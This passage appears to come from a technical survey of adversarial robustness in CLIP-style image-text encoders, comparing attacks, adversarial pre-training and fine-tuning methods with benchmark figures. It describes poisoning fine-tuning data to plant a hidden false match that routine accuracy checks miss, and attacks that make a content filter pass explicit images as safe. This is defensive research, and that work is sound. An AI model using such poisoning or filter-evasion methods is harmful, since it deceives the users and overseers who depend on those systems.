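An attack that maximises a well-trained encoder's contrastive loss can stall. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100, so a caption that scores 0.2 below the correct one gets a relative weight of $e^{-20}$, or about 0.000000002, which half precision rounds to zero. If every incorrect caption scores at least that far below and the program computes the loss in half precision, the gradient vanishes and PGD stops moving. Attacking the cosine similarity directly avoids this.

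Even at a fixed budget, the strength of the attack can change the conclusion. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA's captioning at 8/255. The FARE version kept an average CIDEr score of 39.0 under a half-precision attack that used one reference caption per picture. A stronger attack, which used several reference captions and retried the pictures that had resisted at higher precision, reduced the score to 13.0. Two thirds of the apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the first attack.

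A simple check is to keep raising the perturbation budget until the attacker can change any pixel freely. The attacker could then replace the original picture with the target picture, so an attack that still cannot reach the target's embedding has an optimisation problem. A failure at 8/255 can count as evidence of robustness only after this problem has been ruled out.

### A comparison of 36 vision models

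Comparing models already trained on different amounts of data takes less compute than training new ones, but it is less controlled. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The classifiers included CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, as well as models trained on labelled images.

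None of the attacks used gradients. They recoloured pictures, covered them with geometric patterns, moved objects to new backgrounds and added blur, noise or weather effects. One test replaced photographs with paintings, sketches and other artworks. The changes had no size limit and were often obvious. The researchers measured success as the share of correctly classified pictures that a model misclassified after the change. In the artwork test, they had to estimate this share from the fall in accuracy.

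On average, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together:

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} P,$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $P$ the number of parameters. From the smallest training set to the largest, the data-only formula predicts a fall of about 13 points, but the joint formula attributes only 2 of them to data. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore come from model size.

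A nearly controlled comparison suggests that data size does matter somewhat, though one pair of models can't settle the question. Two CLIP ViT-L/14 models trained on MetaCLIP collections of 400 million and 2.5 billion image-text pairs had average attack success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%, respectively. The data-only formula predicts a difference of 2.5 points, which is closer to the observed 2.8 than the joint formula's prediction of about 0.4.

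Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as much data. Curation did not help against every attack. A ViT-L/14 trained on two billion heavily filtered pairs resisted mild circular patterns better than the smaller MetaCLIP model (15.0% versus 23.2%) but did worse under the densest ones (87.7% versus 83.0%). The researchers suggest that the filter may have removed partly hidden objects from the training data.

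Differences between training objectives were smaller. The average attack success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and 34.3% for supervised models, but the groups overlapped widely. They also differ in model size and training data, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the objective.

The study compares two copies of BEiTv2, a Vision Transformer, with the same pre-training but different fine-tuning. One was fine-tuned directly on the standard ImageNet labels, and the other was fine-tuned on a larger set of ImageNet classes first. The extra stage lowered average success from 25.4% to 20.1%, but barely changed it for recoloured pictures.

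These rankings don't predict resistance to gradient attacks. DINOv2 was the most robust family here, yet Pulfer and colleagues' PGD attack ruined retrieval even with their largest DINOv2 model. Tests with obvious patterns and recolouring measure whether a model can recognise an object in unusual conditions. PGD searches for the few pixel directions to which the model is most sensitive, and better recognition doesn't necessarily remove that sensitivity.

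### Adversarial pre-training

Ordinary pre-training gives an encoder no direct reason to resist such a search, but adversarial pre-training does. For each batch of images $x$ and texts $t$, the training program first finds perturbations that raise the contrastive loss $L$, then updates the encoder's weights $\theta$ to lower it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,t).$$

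Wang and colleagues trained their encoder, ΔCLIP, on about a billion web images. They pre-trained the text network on ordinary data and froze it, then trained the image network against attacks. The image network first processed 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two PGD steps each, and then went through shorter stages with larger images and more steps. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, and starting with small images reduces this.

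ΔCLIP ranked the correct picture first for 49.2% of ordinary COCO captions, compared with 37.1% for a large OpenAI version of CLIP and 34.2% for a FARE version. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other two and learned from different data with improved captions, so the result shows that an adversarially pre-trained encoder can retrieve well, but not that adversarial pre-training improves retrieval.

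Wang and colleagues measured robustness on classification rather than retrieval. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, 35.4% for FARE and none for ordinary CLIP. The benefit depends on the kind of picture. On car models, ΔCLIP kept 88.0% accuracy and FARE kept 12.7%, but on satellite photographs ΔCLIP's accuracy fell from 37.8% to 5.0%, while FARE kept 11.1%.

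Malik and colleagues compared more training histories by putting different encoders in LLaVA and training the rest of the system as usual. The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary pictures and the second is for the stronger attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Adversarial training | Captioning | Question answering |
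|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6% / 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled ImageNet pictures, from random weights | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | Image-text pre-training, then ImageNet | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6% / 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Image-text pre-training only | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L scored three times as high as FARE on captions under attack. Their image networks are the same size, but AdvXLCLIP-L got far more adversarial training, on much more varied data. The comparison therefore supports large-scale adversarial pre-training over short fine-tuning on ImageNet, but it does not show whether the advantage comes from starting adversarial training early or from doing more of it.

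Malik and colleagues also conclude that pairing images with text is the critical factor, and that scale with images alone is not enough. Their evidence for this is weaker because the image-only ViT-B/16 is a smaller network trained on about a million images, whereas the image-text encoders were trained on web-scale data. A separate classification test included larger image-only networks, but these were also trained only on ImageNet. The study did not test any encoder adversarially pre-trained on web-scale data containing only images.

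ViT-B/16 kept 13% of its captioning score and 28% of its question-answering score under attack, close to FARE's 15% and 29%. Its low scores under attack therefore come mainly from poor performance on ordinary images. Learning from images alone may have made its features less useful to a language model without making them easier to attack.

Some of this should carry over to retrieval. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the visual features of ordinary and attacked images, which was about 0.53 for CLIP and 0.95 for AdvXLCLIP-L after further adversarial training of LLaVA. If an attack changes the features that reach the language model less, it probably changes the retrieval embedding less too.

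The size of the benefit doesn't carry over from captioning to retrieval. A caption can remain mostly right after a moderate shift in the image embedding, while a search result may change as soon as one of 25,000 competing candidates scores higher. LLaVA's language model also learns to interpret whichever encoder it is given, whereas a dual encoder has to match fixed text embeddings. Sawai and Zhou's GapAttack results also differed between captioning and retrieval, so the order of encoders by robustness may differ between the two tasks. AdvXLCLIP was trained on image-text pairs, so attacking it on COCO retrieval would be an obvious next test.

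### Whether robustness survives further training

Most users fine-tune an encoder on their own data, so robust pre-training is much less useful if fine-tuning removes the robustness. In classification, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, combined adversarial pre-training with adversarial fine-tuning and improved accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points over the previous best. Because both stages were adversarial, the result does not show that robustness lasts through ordinary fine-tuning.

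*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model's starting weights affect its robustness after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods that change few weights gave poor robustness when the pre-trained model was not robust, even with adversarial training. With a robust pre-trained model, training only a new final layer preserved robustness well and on some datasets beat fine-tuning the whole network.

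Malik and colleagues found similar results in LLaVA. Adversarial training of a system built on ordinary CLIP lowered its captioning score on ordinary images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left it at zero under the stronger attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L as a frozen encoder, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. When they also updated the encoder's weights, the score fell to 35.1, so the encoder lost robustness even though the additional training was adversarial.

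Wang and colleagues had a better result without freezing the encoder, ΔCLIP, which they updated at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the system. At 8/255, adversarial training then raised LLaVA's accuracy on one question-answering dataset from 41.1% to 52.4%. The slower updates may have protected the encoder, but the two studies also used different encoders and training attacks.

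The AdvXL encoders show the effect of a later training stage most directly. AdvXLCLIP-H and AdvXL-H are the same size and share their image-text adversarial pre-training, but AdvXL-H was then trained adversarially on ImageNet labels. Its average captioning score was lower on ordinary images (82.9 against 100.0) and under the stronger attack (32.9 against 44.2). When adapting a robust encoder to retrieval, it is probably safest to start by freezing it and training only a small layer on top, though nobody seems to have tested this on retrieval under attack.

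### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add material to the training data can train the encoder to make a wrong match. The queries and pictures are then unaltered at search time, so limits on pixel changes no longer matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of attack on text-to-image retrieval in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* by poisoning the data used to fine-tune CLIP.

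One experiment paired captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes. The 125 mismatched pairs made up 0.08% of the training data, which came from Flickr30K and PASCAL, a smaller labelled collection. The test used new captions and photographs, so the model had to learn a general link between sheep and aeroplanes rather than memorise particular pairs.

The researchers also froze one or both networks during fine-tuning to see which one learned the false link. The table shows how often a caption about sheep retrieved an aeroplane, and the average position of the highest-ranked aeroplane:

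| Networks trained on the poisoned data | Aeroplane first | Aeroplane in top ten | Average best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 28.0% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Image only | 20.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| Text only | 25.6% | 91.2% | 3.5 |
| Neither (pre-trained CLIP) | 0% | 3.2% | 47.9 |

The attack worked through either network alone, so freezing one of them gives little protection. Poisoning hardly changed ordinary retrieval. The correct picture was in the top ten for 97.1% of captions after clean fine-tuning and 96.8% after poisoned fine-tuning, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the poisoning.

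The attack was weaker on COCO, where the researchers linked captions about boats with pictures of dogs. The poisoned model returned a dog in the top ten for 51.6% of these captions, compared with 14.0% for pre-trained CLIP, but ranked a dog first for only 1.2%. Poisoning also worked across datasets. After fine-tuning on poisoned data from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with many short descriptions, CLIP returned an aeroplane in the top ten for 96.0% of sheep captions from PASCAL.

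Because the false pairs visibly don't match, a separate copy of CLIP could filter many of them out. Yang, He and colleagues removed every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.20. After fine-tuning on the remaining data, the highest-ranked aeroplane fell to an average position of 49, and ordinary retrieval stayed about as good as before. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to choose pairs that pass it, but the experiments did not test this.

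Further fine-tuning on clean data also removed the false link. The share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in the top ten fell from 93.6% to 3.2% after only 50 batches of Visual Genome data, about 2% of one pass. At 100 times the learning rate used for the original fine-tuning, however, the share was still 47.2% after five passes. All these experiments used poisoned data during fine-tuning, and a false link planted among hundreds of millions of pre-training pairs could be harder to find and remove.

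## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder

Adversarial pre-training takes web-scale data and a lot of computation. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained encoder, and for a small version of CLIP it takes three to seven hours on two consumer graphics cards. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, CLIP trained with the strongest of eight methods ranked a correct caption first for 58.7% of attacked Flickr30K images, compared with 0.3% for ordinary CLIP. Recall on unaltered images fell by only 1.5 points. However, the attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 and did not alter the captions.

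### The training loop

All the methods use the same training loop as adversarial pre-training. PGD perturbs each batch of images to increase a chosen loss, and the optimizer then updates the image encoder to reduce it. Each batch needs new perturbations because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed.

Adversarial fine-tuning usually uses only two to five PGD steps because it repeats them for every batch. The text encoder normally stays frozen, so a retrieval system can keep its stored caption embeddings but has to recompute all its image embeddings.

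The methods differ mainly in their loss functions. Each loss pulls the adversarial image's embedding toward a reference, and the choice of reference largely determines which abilities CLIP retains after fine-tuning.

### What each objective holds fixed

In the table, $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $f_\theta$ is the one being trained. $p_0(x)$ and $p_\theta(x)$ are the probabilities these encoders assign to a list of candidate texts for image $x$. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

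| Method | Loss for the altered picture | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$ | The picture's class label $y$ |
| FARE | $\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$ | The original embedding of the unaltered picture |
| PMG-AFT | TeCoA's loss, plus KL between $p_\theta(x+\delta)$ and both $p_0(x+\delta)$ and $p_\theta(x)$ | The label and two sets of predictions |
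| Sim-CLIP | $-\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x))$ | Agreement between the altered and unaltered views |
| LORE | Movement under attack, subject to $\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\rVert\le\rho$ | A limit on how far unaltered pictures may move |

TeCoA, the first of these methods, trains on ImageNet and turns each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". This suits retrieval poorly because it pulls every picture of a dog toward the same sentence, while retrieval requires telling those pictures apart.

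FARE (2024) needs no labels. The target for each image is its embedding from the original encoder, so anything built on that encoder should keep working with the fine-tuned one. Part of FARE's loss penalises changes in the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores.

PMG-AFT, also from 2024, compares the fine-tuned model's predictions for an altered image with the original model's predictions for the same image. If the attack also fools the original model, the fine-tuned model is compared with wrong predictions. AGFT, a 2026 method, avoids this by using the original model's predictions for the unaltered image.

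Sim-CLIP's loss compares two views of a picture, both embedded by the encoder being trained. Sim-CLIP blocks the gradient through one view to discourage the encoder from satisfying this loss by giving every picture the same embedding. LORE, from 2025, treats performance on ordinary pictures as a constraint instead of adding another term to the loss, so a system owner can set in advance how much the embeddings of those pictures may change.

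The comparisons below also include TGA-ZSR, which adds a term that keeps the encoder's attention on the parts of the image that match the text, and QT-AFT, which combines FARE's loss with detailed captions.

### From embedding shift to ranking

A search result depends on the order of the similarities, so the size of an embedding's movement is only part of the story. If the image embedding moves by $\Delta$, the lead of caption embedding $v_1$ over $v_2$ changes by $(v_1-v_2)\cdot\Delta$. To reverse their order, an attack has to cancel the whole lead, which requires

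$$\|\Delta\|\ \ge\ \frac{\text{lead}}{\|v_1-v_2\|}.$$

Suppose the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\times0.8}\approx0.632$. If the image's cosine similarity to the right caption is 0.05 higher than to the wrong one, the image embedding must move by at least 0.05/0.632, or about 0.079, to close that gap. Moving it this far turns it by roughly 4.5 degrees and leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.997 to its starting point.

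In a real gallery, each wrong caption has its own threshold, and the lowest one determines how much movement is possible before the correct match loses its rank. In text-to-image retrieval, an altered image that trails by 0.05 needs to move only about 0.05, because it moves directly toward a single caption.

The direction of a movement matters as much as its length. In a 512-dimensional space, a random movement typically has only about 4% of its length along any given line, so it would have to be about 22 times as long as one directly along that line to have the same effect.

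The study that introduced TRAG measured embedding movement and classification errors for CLIP ViT-B/32 on 15 classification datasets, with attacks at 2/255. The table shows the study's distances, converted to cosine similarities with the original model's embedding of the unaltered image. The last column is the share of the original model's correct predictions that the fine-tuned model still gets right under attack.

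| Method | Similarity, unaltered picture | Similarity, attacked picture | Correct predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 34.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.82 | 0.81 | 42.6% |
| FARE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 39.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.67 | 0.65 | 36.7% |
| QT-AFT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 40.5% |
| AGFT | 0.70 | 0.69 | 45.0% |
| TRAG | 0.88 | 0.86 | 46.3% |

FARE kept embeddings closest to their original positions, but it preserved fewer correct predictions than AGFT, which moved the embeddings much further. Closeness to the original embedding is therefore a poor predictor of robustness on its own.

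Fine-tuning causes most of the movement, and the attack adds little. If the attack moves an embedding roughly at right angles to the shift from fine-tuning, the distances imply that the attack's shift is about 0.12 to 0.18. This is more than the 0.079 in the example, so an attack of this size could reverse the order of the two captions if it moved the embedding in the right direction.

### Keeping to the pre-training objective

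TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT normally train on ImageNet, although CLIP learned from captioned web images. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead follow CLIP's pre-training. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million captioned web images and uses CLIP's contrastive loss both to create the attacks and to update the encoder. This loss compares each image with every caption in the batch, so PGD alters all the images in a batch jointly.

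They tested classification on 14 datasets at 1/255 with AutoAttack, a standard series of strong attacks. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

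The first penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions for altered pictures close to both the original model's predictions for the same altered pictures and the fine-tuned model's predictions for the unaltered versions. Used alone, it raised accuracy under attack to 37.4% but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The second penalty applies the same constraint to embeddings. Used alone, it raised ordinary accuracy to 57.5% but barely changed accuracy under attack.

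The objective and the data both seem to matter. Xing and colleagues had a model write captions for ImageNet, then trained on the captioned images with the contrastive loss. This worked better than earlier methods but worse than training on web pictures. Training on ImageNet also gives an advantage on ImageNet itself. PMG-AFT scored 39.4% on attacked ImageNet pictures and AdvFLYP 31.2%, but on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object AdvFLYP scored slightly higher, 42.5% to 41.0%.

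### Training attacks built on one sentence

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack used in training. Most methods that train on labels use attacks that weaken the match between an image and a single template sentence, such as "A photo of a dog". An attack could weaken that match and still leave the image close to other descriptions of a dog.

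To check this, they attacked pictures of six kinds of animal. The attack lowered every picture's similarity with the template, but it lowered the similarity with fuller descriptions, written by a language model, for only 64.8% of the pictures. A perturbation with no systematic effect on those descriptions would lower about half of the scores, so the attack transferred poorly to them. A third score compares the descriptions with separate crops of the picture, and the attack lowered it for 28.6% of the pictures. Cropping may itself disrupt the perturbation, so 64.8% is the better measure of how much the wording matters.

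The SAFT method has a language model describe each class, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, and attacks the image's average similarity with them. As with hubs, this is the same as attacking the image's similarity with the average of the text embeddings. Keeping only the closest descriptions removes the language model's factual errors, and this filter alone raised accuracy under attack from 33.6% to 35.4%.

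SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss and trains a somewhat stronger defence. After training on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 other datasets under PGD at 1/255, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, SAFT's lead fell from 3.9 points to 1.2, so the PGD result overstates the difference.

SAFT also helps when the wording is standard. Across 13 templates on three of the datasets, it gained 6.4 points with the standard template and at most 7.0 with any other.

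Retrieval is where varied descriptions should help most, since no two users write quite the same query. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured recall under AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Method | COCO, image-to-text | COCO, text-to-image | Flickr30K, image-to-text | Flickr30K, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA-ZSR | 41.6% | 34.3% | 69.4% | 61.1% |
| SAFT | 43.3% | 35.4% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

SAFT's gains are between one and three points over a single competitor, and there are no figures for ordinary recall. SAFT also needed 39 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 21 for TGA-ZSR, and took about 40% longer per pass through the data.

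### Protecting some directions more than others

FARE penalises movement equally in every direction, including directions that no caption depends on. Matching predictions is more selective. For small movements, its penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big[(v_i-v_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to candidate text $i$. Each term in the sum penalises a change in the lead of one text over another, which is the quantity that determines rankings.

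However, this penalty barely protects a match to which the original model gives a high probability. If the model gives two texts equal probabilities of 0.5, the product $p_i p_j$ is 0.25, but if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the product is only about 0.01. The penalty also doesn't cover texts that are missing from the list of candidates, and a search engine's future queries can't be listed in advance.

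TRAG estimates which embedding directions matter for texts in general. It calculates how the embedding of each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names would move if the vectors representing its words changed slightly. The directions in which a name's embedding moves most stand in for possible changes of meaning, and TRAG penalises movement of the image embedding most strongly along them. For each image, it gives the most weight to the class names that the original CLIP scores as most relevant. The text calculations are done only once and take about six minutes.

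The ablations suggest that this weighting contributes little. On 16 classification datasets, TRAG averaged 59.6% on ordinary images and 35.1% under attack at 2/255. Replacing its penalty with one that is equal in all directions, and changing nothing else, gave 58.7% and 34.4%. FARE scored 57.1% and 29.3%, so most of TRAG's lead over it must come from other differences, such as training on labels as well as a penalty. The small gain from the weighting appears to be real, because TRAG's results varied by only a few hundredths of a point between training runs.

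### Recall with and without an attack

The TRAG study also has the most complete retrieval test. It fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, CoCa and SigLIP on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, using all eight methods. Most of these methods normally rely on class labels, which the captions presumably replaced here. The attack ran 20 steps of PGD on the images at 2/255, lowering each image's average similarity to its own captions.

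These are the results for CLIP. Each cell gives recall at 1 on ordinary pictures, then under attack.

| Method | Flickr30K, image-to-text | Flickr30K, text-to-image | COCO, image-to-text | COCO, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.6% / 0.3% | 62.1% / 0.2% | 53.2% / 0.1% | 33.3% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 69.2% / 45.0% | 56.0% / 34.4% | 41.3% / 21.9% | 28.0% / 15.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 76.0% / 54.7% | 59.4% / 42.2% | 45.6% / 29.7% | 30.7% / 19.1% |
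| FARE | 78.7% / 52.5% | 61.6% / 39.3% | 45.0% / 25.7% | 31.3% / 17.4% |
| TGA-ZSR | 75.1% / 49.3% | 61.7% / 38.6% | 45.9% / 25.6% | 33.2% / 17.2% |
| QT-AFT | 80.6% / 55.1% | 64.5% / 44.8% | 46.1% / 28.1% | 34.3% / 20.2% |
| AGFT | 77.2% / 56.8% | 60.7% / 43.0% | 45.8% / 29.8% | 31.3% / 19.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 75.9% / 54.0% | 60.4% / 42.9% | 44.6% / 27.4% | 31.5% / 19.2% |
| TRAG | 81.1% / 58.7% | 65.8% / 46.7% | 49.2% / 31.0% | 35.8% / 21.6% |

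The other two encoders started from higher recall. The next table gives their image-to-text results in the same form.

| Method | CoCa, Flickr30K | CoCa, COCO | SigLIP, Flickr30K | SigLIP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.1% / 6.9% | 62.9% / 3.3% | 88.3% / 1.0% | 63.9% / 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 76.3% / 43.5% | 50.1% / 23.4% | 71.9% / 39.4% | 47.8% / 22.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 80.0% / 55.7% | 52.3% / 32.2% | 72.8% / 49.0% | 48.8% / 29.9% |
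| FARE | 84.9% / 61.6% | 54.1% / 34.5% | 80.7% / 51.1% | 53.1% / 28.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 78.7% / 53.0% | 52.0% / 31.1% | 77.7% / 46.1% | 54.6% / 28.1% |
| QT-AFT | 86.4% / 65.8% | 57.4% / 38.1% | 82.8% / 55.0% | 56.9% / 32.4% |
| AGFT | 79.6% / 58.1% | 53.3% / 33.4% | 77.3% / 55.5% | 54.6% / 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 80.5% / 59.2% | 52.3% / 33.5% | 76.9% / 54.2% | 52.0% / 32.1% |
| TRAG | 87.0% / 67.4% | 60.0% / 42.2% | 84.2% / 62.1% | 59.7% / 37.9% |

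TRAG has the highest recall of the fine-tuned models in every column, with and without an attack. Its lead under attack is partly a result of its higher ordinary recall. On COCO with CLIP, TRAG kept 63% of its ordinary image-to-text recall under attack, while AGFT and PMG-AFT each kept 65%. With CoCa, however, TRAG kept the largest share.

The loss of recall on unattacked inputs ranges from slight to severe. CLIP's image-to-text recall on Flickr30K fell by 13.4 points with TeCoA and by 1.5 with TRAG. In text-to-image retrieval, QT-AFT and TRAG improved on the original CLIP, perhaps because the training captions resemble those in the tests. The comparison doesn't include a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the same data without attacks, which would show how much recall is lost to the adversarial part of the training. CoCa and SigLIP were better at retrieval than CLIP before fine-tuning, and they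 lost recall in both directions with every method.

Most of the damage on Flickr30K consists of small drops in rank. With TRAG, CLIP still ranked a correct caption in the top ten for 88.7% of attacked images, compared with 97.2% of unattacked ones. On COCO, which has a larger gallery, the figure fell from 83.1% to 64.9%.

AdvFLYP does less well here than in the tests by Xing and colleagues. On CLIP, PMG-AFT beats it in image-to-text retrieval and trails it slightly in text-to-image retrieval, whereas AdvFLYP had been ahead in classification. All the methods now train on captioned web pictures, so AdvFLYP no longer has better data than its competitors. Its original advantage may therefore have come partly from the choice of pictures. The methods also differ in how long they train, because each kept its usual schedule, equivalent to two passes over ImageNet for FARE and QT-AFT, five for TRAG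 and ten for TeCoA. The tables therefore compare complete training recipes as well as objectives.

### Searching with pictures

A robust image encoder is also useful for tasks that don't involve text. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tested a content filter that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a gallery of 1,500 images, split equally between safe, sexually explicit and borderline. The attacker tried to make the filter label explicit images as safe, or the reverse, by moving each one toward 16 images of the other kind. None of those 16 was in the gallery, so the attacker needed access to the encoder but not to the gallery.

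The robust encoders had trained on ImageNet at 4/255, and the attack used 8/255. Each cell gives the share of pictures that the filter labelled correctly, without and with an attack:

| Encoder | Explicit pictures | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% / 4.2% | 89.4% / 1.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% / 5.4% | 88.6% / 0.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% / 70.4% | 74.2% / 46.6% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% / 75.0% | 88.6% / 50.6% |

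FARE lost almost nothing on ordinary pictures, while TeCoA lost 13 to 15 points. This fits their training objectives, because FARE's preserves differences between pictures that share an ImageNet label. The attack is targeted, so the results are also rare evidence that fine-tuning makes it harder to move a picture toward a chosen region of the embedding space. But the attack succeeds if it retrieves any neighbour of the right kind, which is easier than retrieving one particular picture.

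In searches for photographs of the same landmark, an untargeted attack at 4/255 reduced the mean average precision of ordinary CLIP and DreamSim to nearly zero. The FARE encoder performed best under attack and had only slightly lower precision than the ordinary models on unaltered queries.

The same study combined the robust encoder with an existing filter, a small classifier on CLIP embeddings that had helped to clean a large web dataset. An attack on the underlying encoder lowered the classifier's detection of explicit pictures from 99.6% to 28.2%. Rejecting a picture when either system flagged it raised detection under attack to at least 91.0%, but lowered the share of ordinary safe pictures that passed from 98.2% to 89.6%.

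Robust encoders also respond differently when an attacker can change pixels without limit. The researchers started from a noisy grey image and altered it to maximise its similarity with a picture or a sentence. This produced only noise with ordinary CLIP, but recognisable objects and colours with the robust versions. Matching a sentence gave less realistic images than matching a picture, which they attribute to the modality gap. The results suggest that an attacker who wants a robust encoder to match an image with a pyramid has to make the image look something like a pyramid.

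### Larger budgets and stronger attacks

The retrieval comparisons stop at 2/255, while many of the attacks on ordinary encoders used 8/255 or 16/255. Classification results show how the trade-off changes with the budget. The TRAG study trained a separate CLIP model for each budget and tested it at the same one. The original CLIP averaged 65.6% on ordinary pictures. The cells give average accuracy on ordinary pictures, then under attack:

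| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 42.9% / 18.9% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
| AGFT | 60.9% / 43.2% | 56.4% / 33.6% | 52.5% / 26.6% | 49.0% / 21.4% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 56.4% / 28.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Training against larger perturbations lowers accuracy on clean images more, and the model is still less accurate under attacks of that size than a model trained and attacked with smaller perturbations. At 4/255, TRAG considerably reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack is less than one percentage point higher than AGFT's.

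A model does much worse when an attack uses a larger perturbation budget than the model was trained on. Xing and colleagues trained AdvFLYP without the penalties at 1/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 34.9% at that budget to 19.0% at 2/255 and 4.2% at 4/255. An encoder fine-tuned at 2/255 may therefore offer little protection against a hub built at 16/255.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. In one set of tests, TGA-ZSR kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same budget, but their version was trained on a different dataset, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Anyone who relies on such a model should test the exact copy they intend to use.

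Recall under attack in the large retrieval comparison is probably too high for similar reasons. The attack only pushed images away from their correct captions. An attack that also pulled them toward wrong captions, as SADCA does, would be a harder test. None of the retrieval tests measured whether an attacker could make a chosen caption rank first.

Fine-tuning the image encoder also does little to defend against attacks on the text, which call for a robust text encoder. Changing one word in each caption lowered TRAG's image-to-text recall at 1 on Flickr30K from 81.1% to 33.1%, and combining separate attacks on the images and captions lowered it to 17.9%. On COCO, recall fell to 4.7% under the combined attack.

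### Small differences that matter

One objection to robust encoders is that training them to ignore small changes could also make them ignore the small details that retrieval often depends on, such as the badge on a car or a digit on a scanned page.

An encoder could be perfectly stable within the pixel limit of 2/255 and still tell similar pictures apart, because two real photographs almost never differ by less than that at every point. Even changing a 3 to an 8 on a page alters some pixels by most of their range.

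Current methods lose some fine distinctions. After fine-tuning with TRAG at 2/255, CLIP's accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad kinds of object, fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. Its accuracy on car models fell from 58.6% to 45.3%, and with TeCoA it fell to 25.3%. Accuracy on satellite images also fell, from 43.7% to 22.8% with TRAG, so part of the problem may be that these images look unlike the training data.

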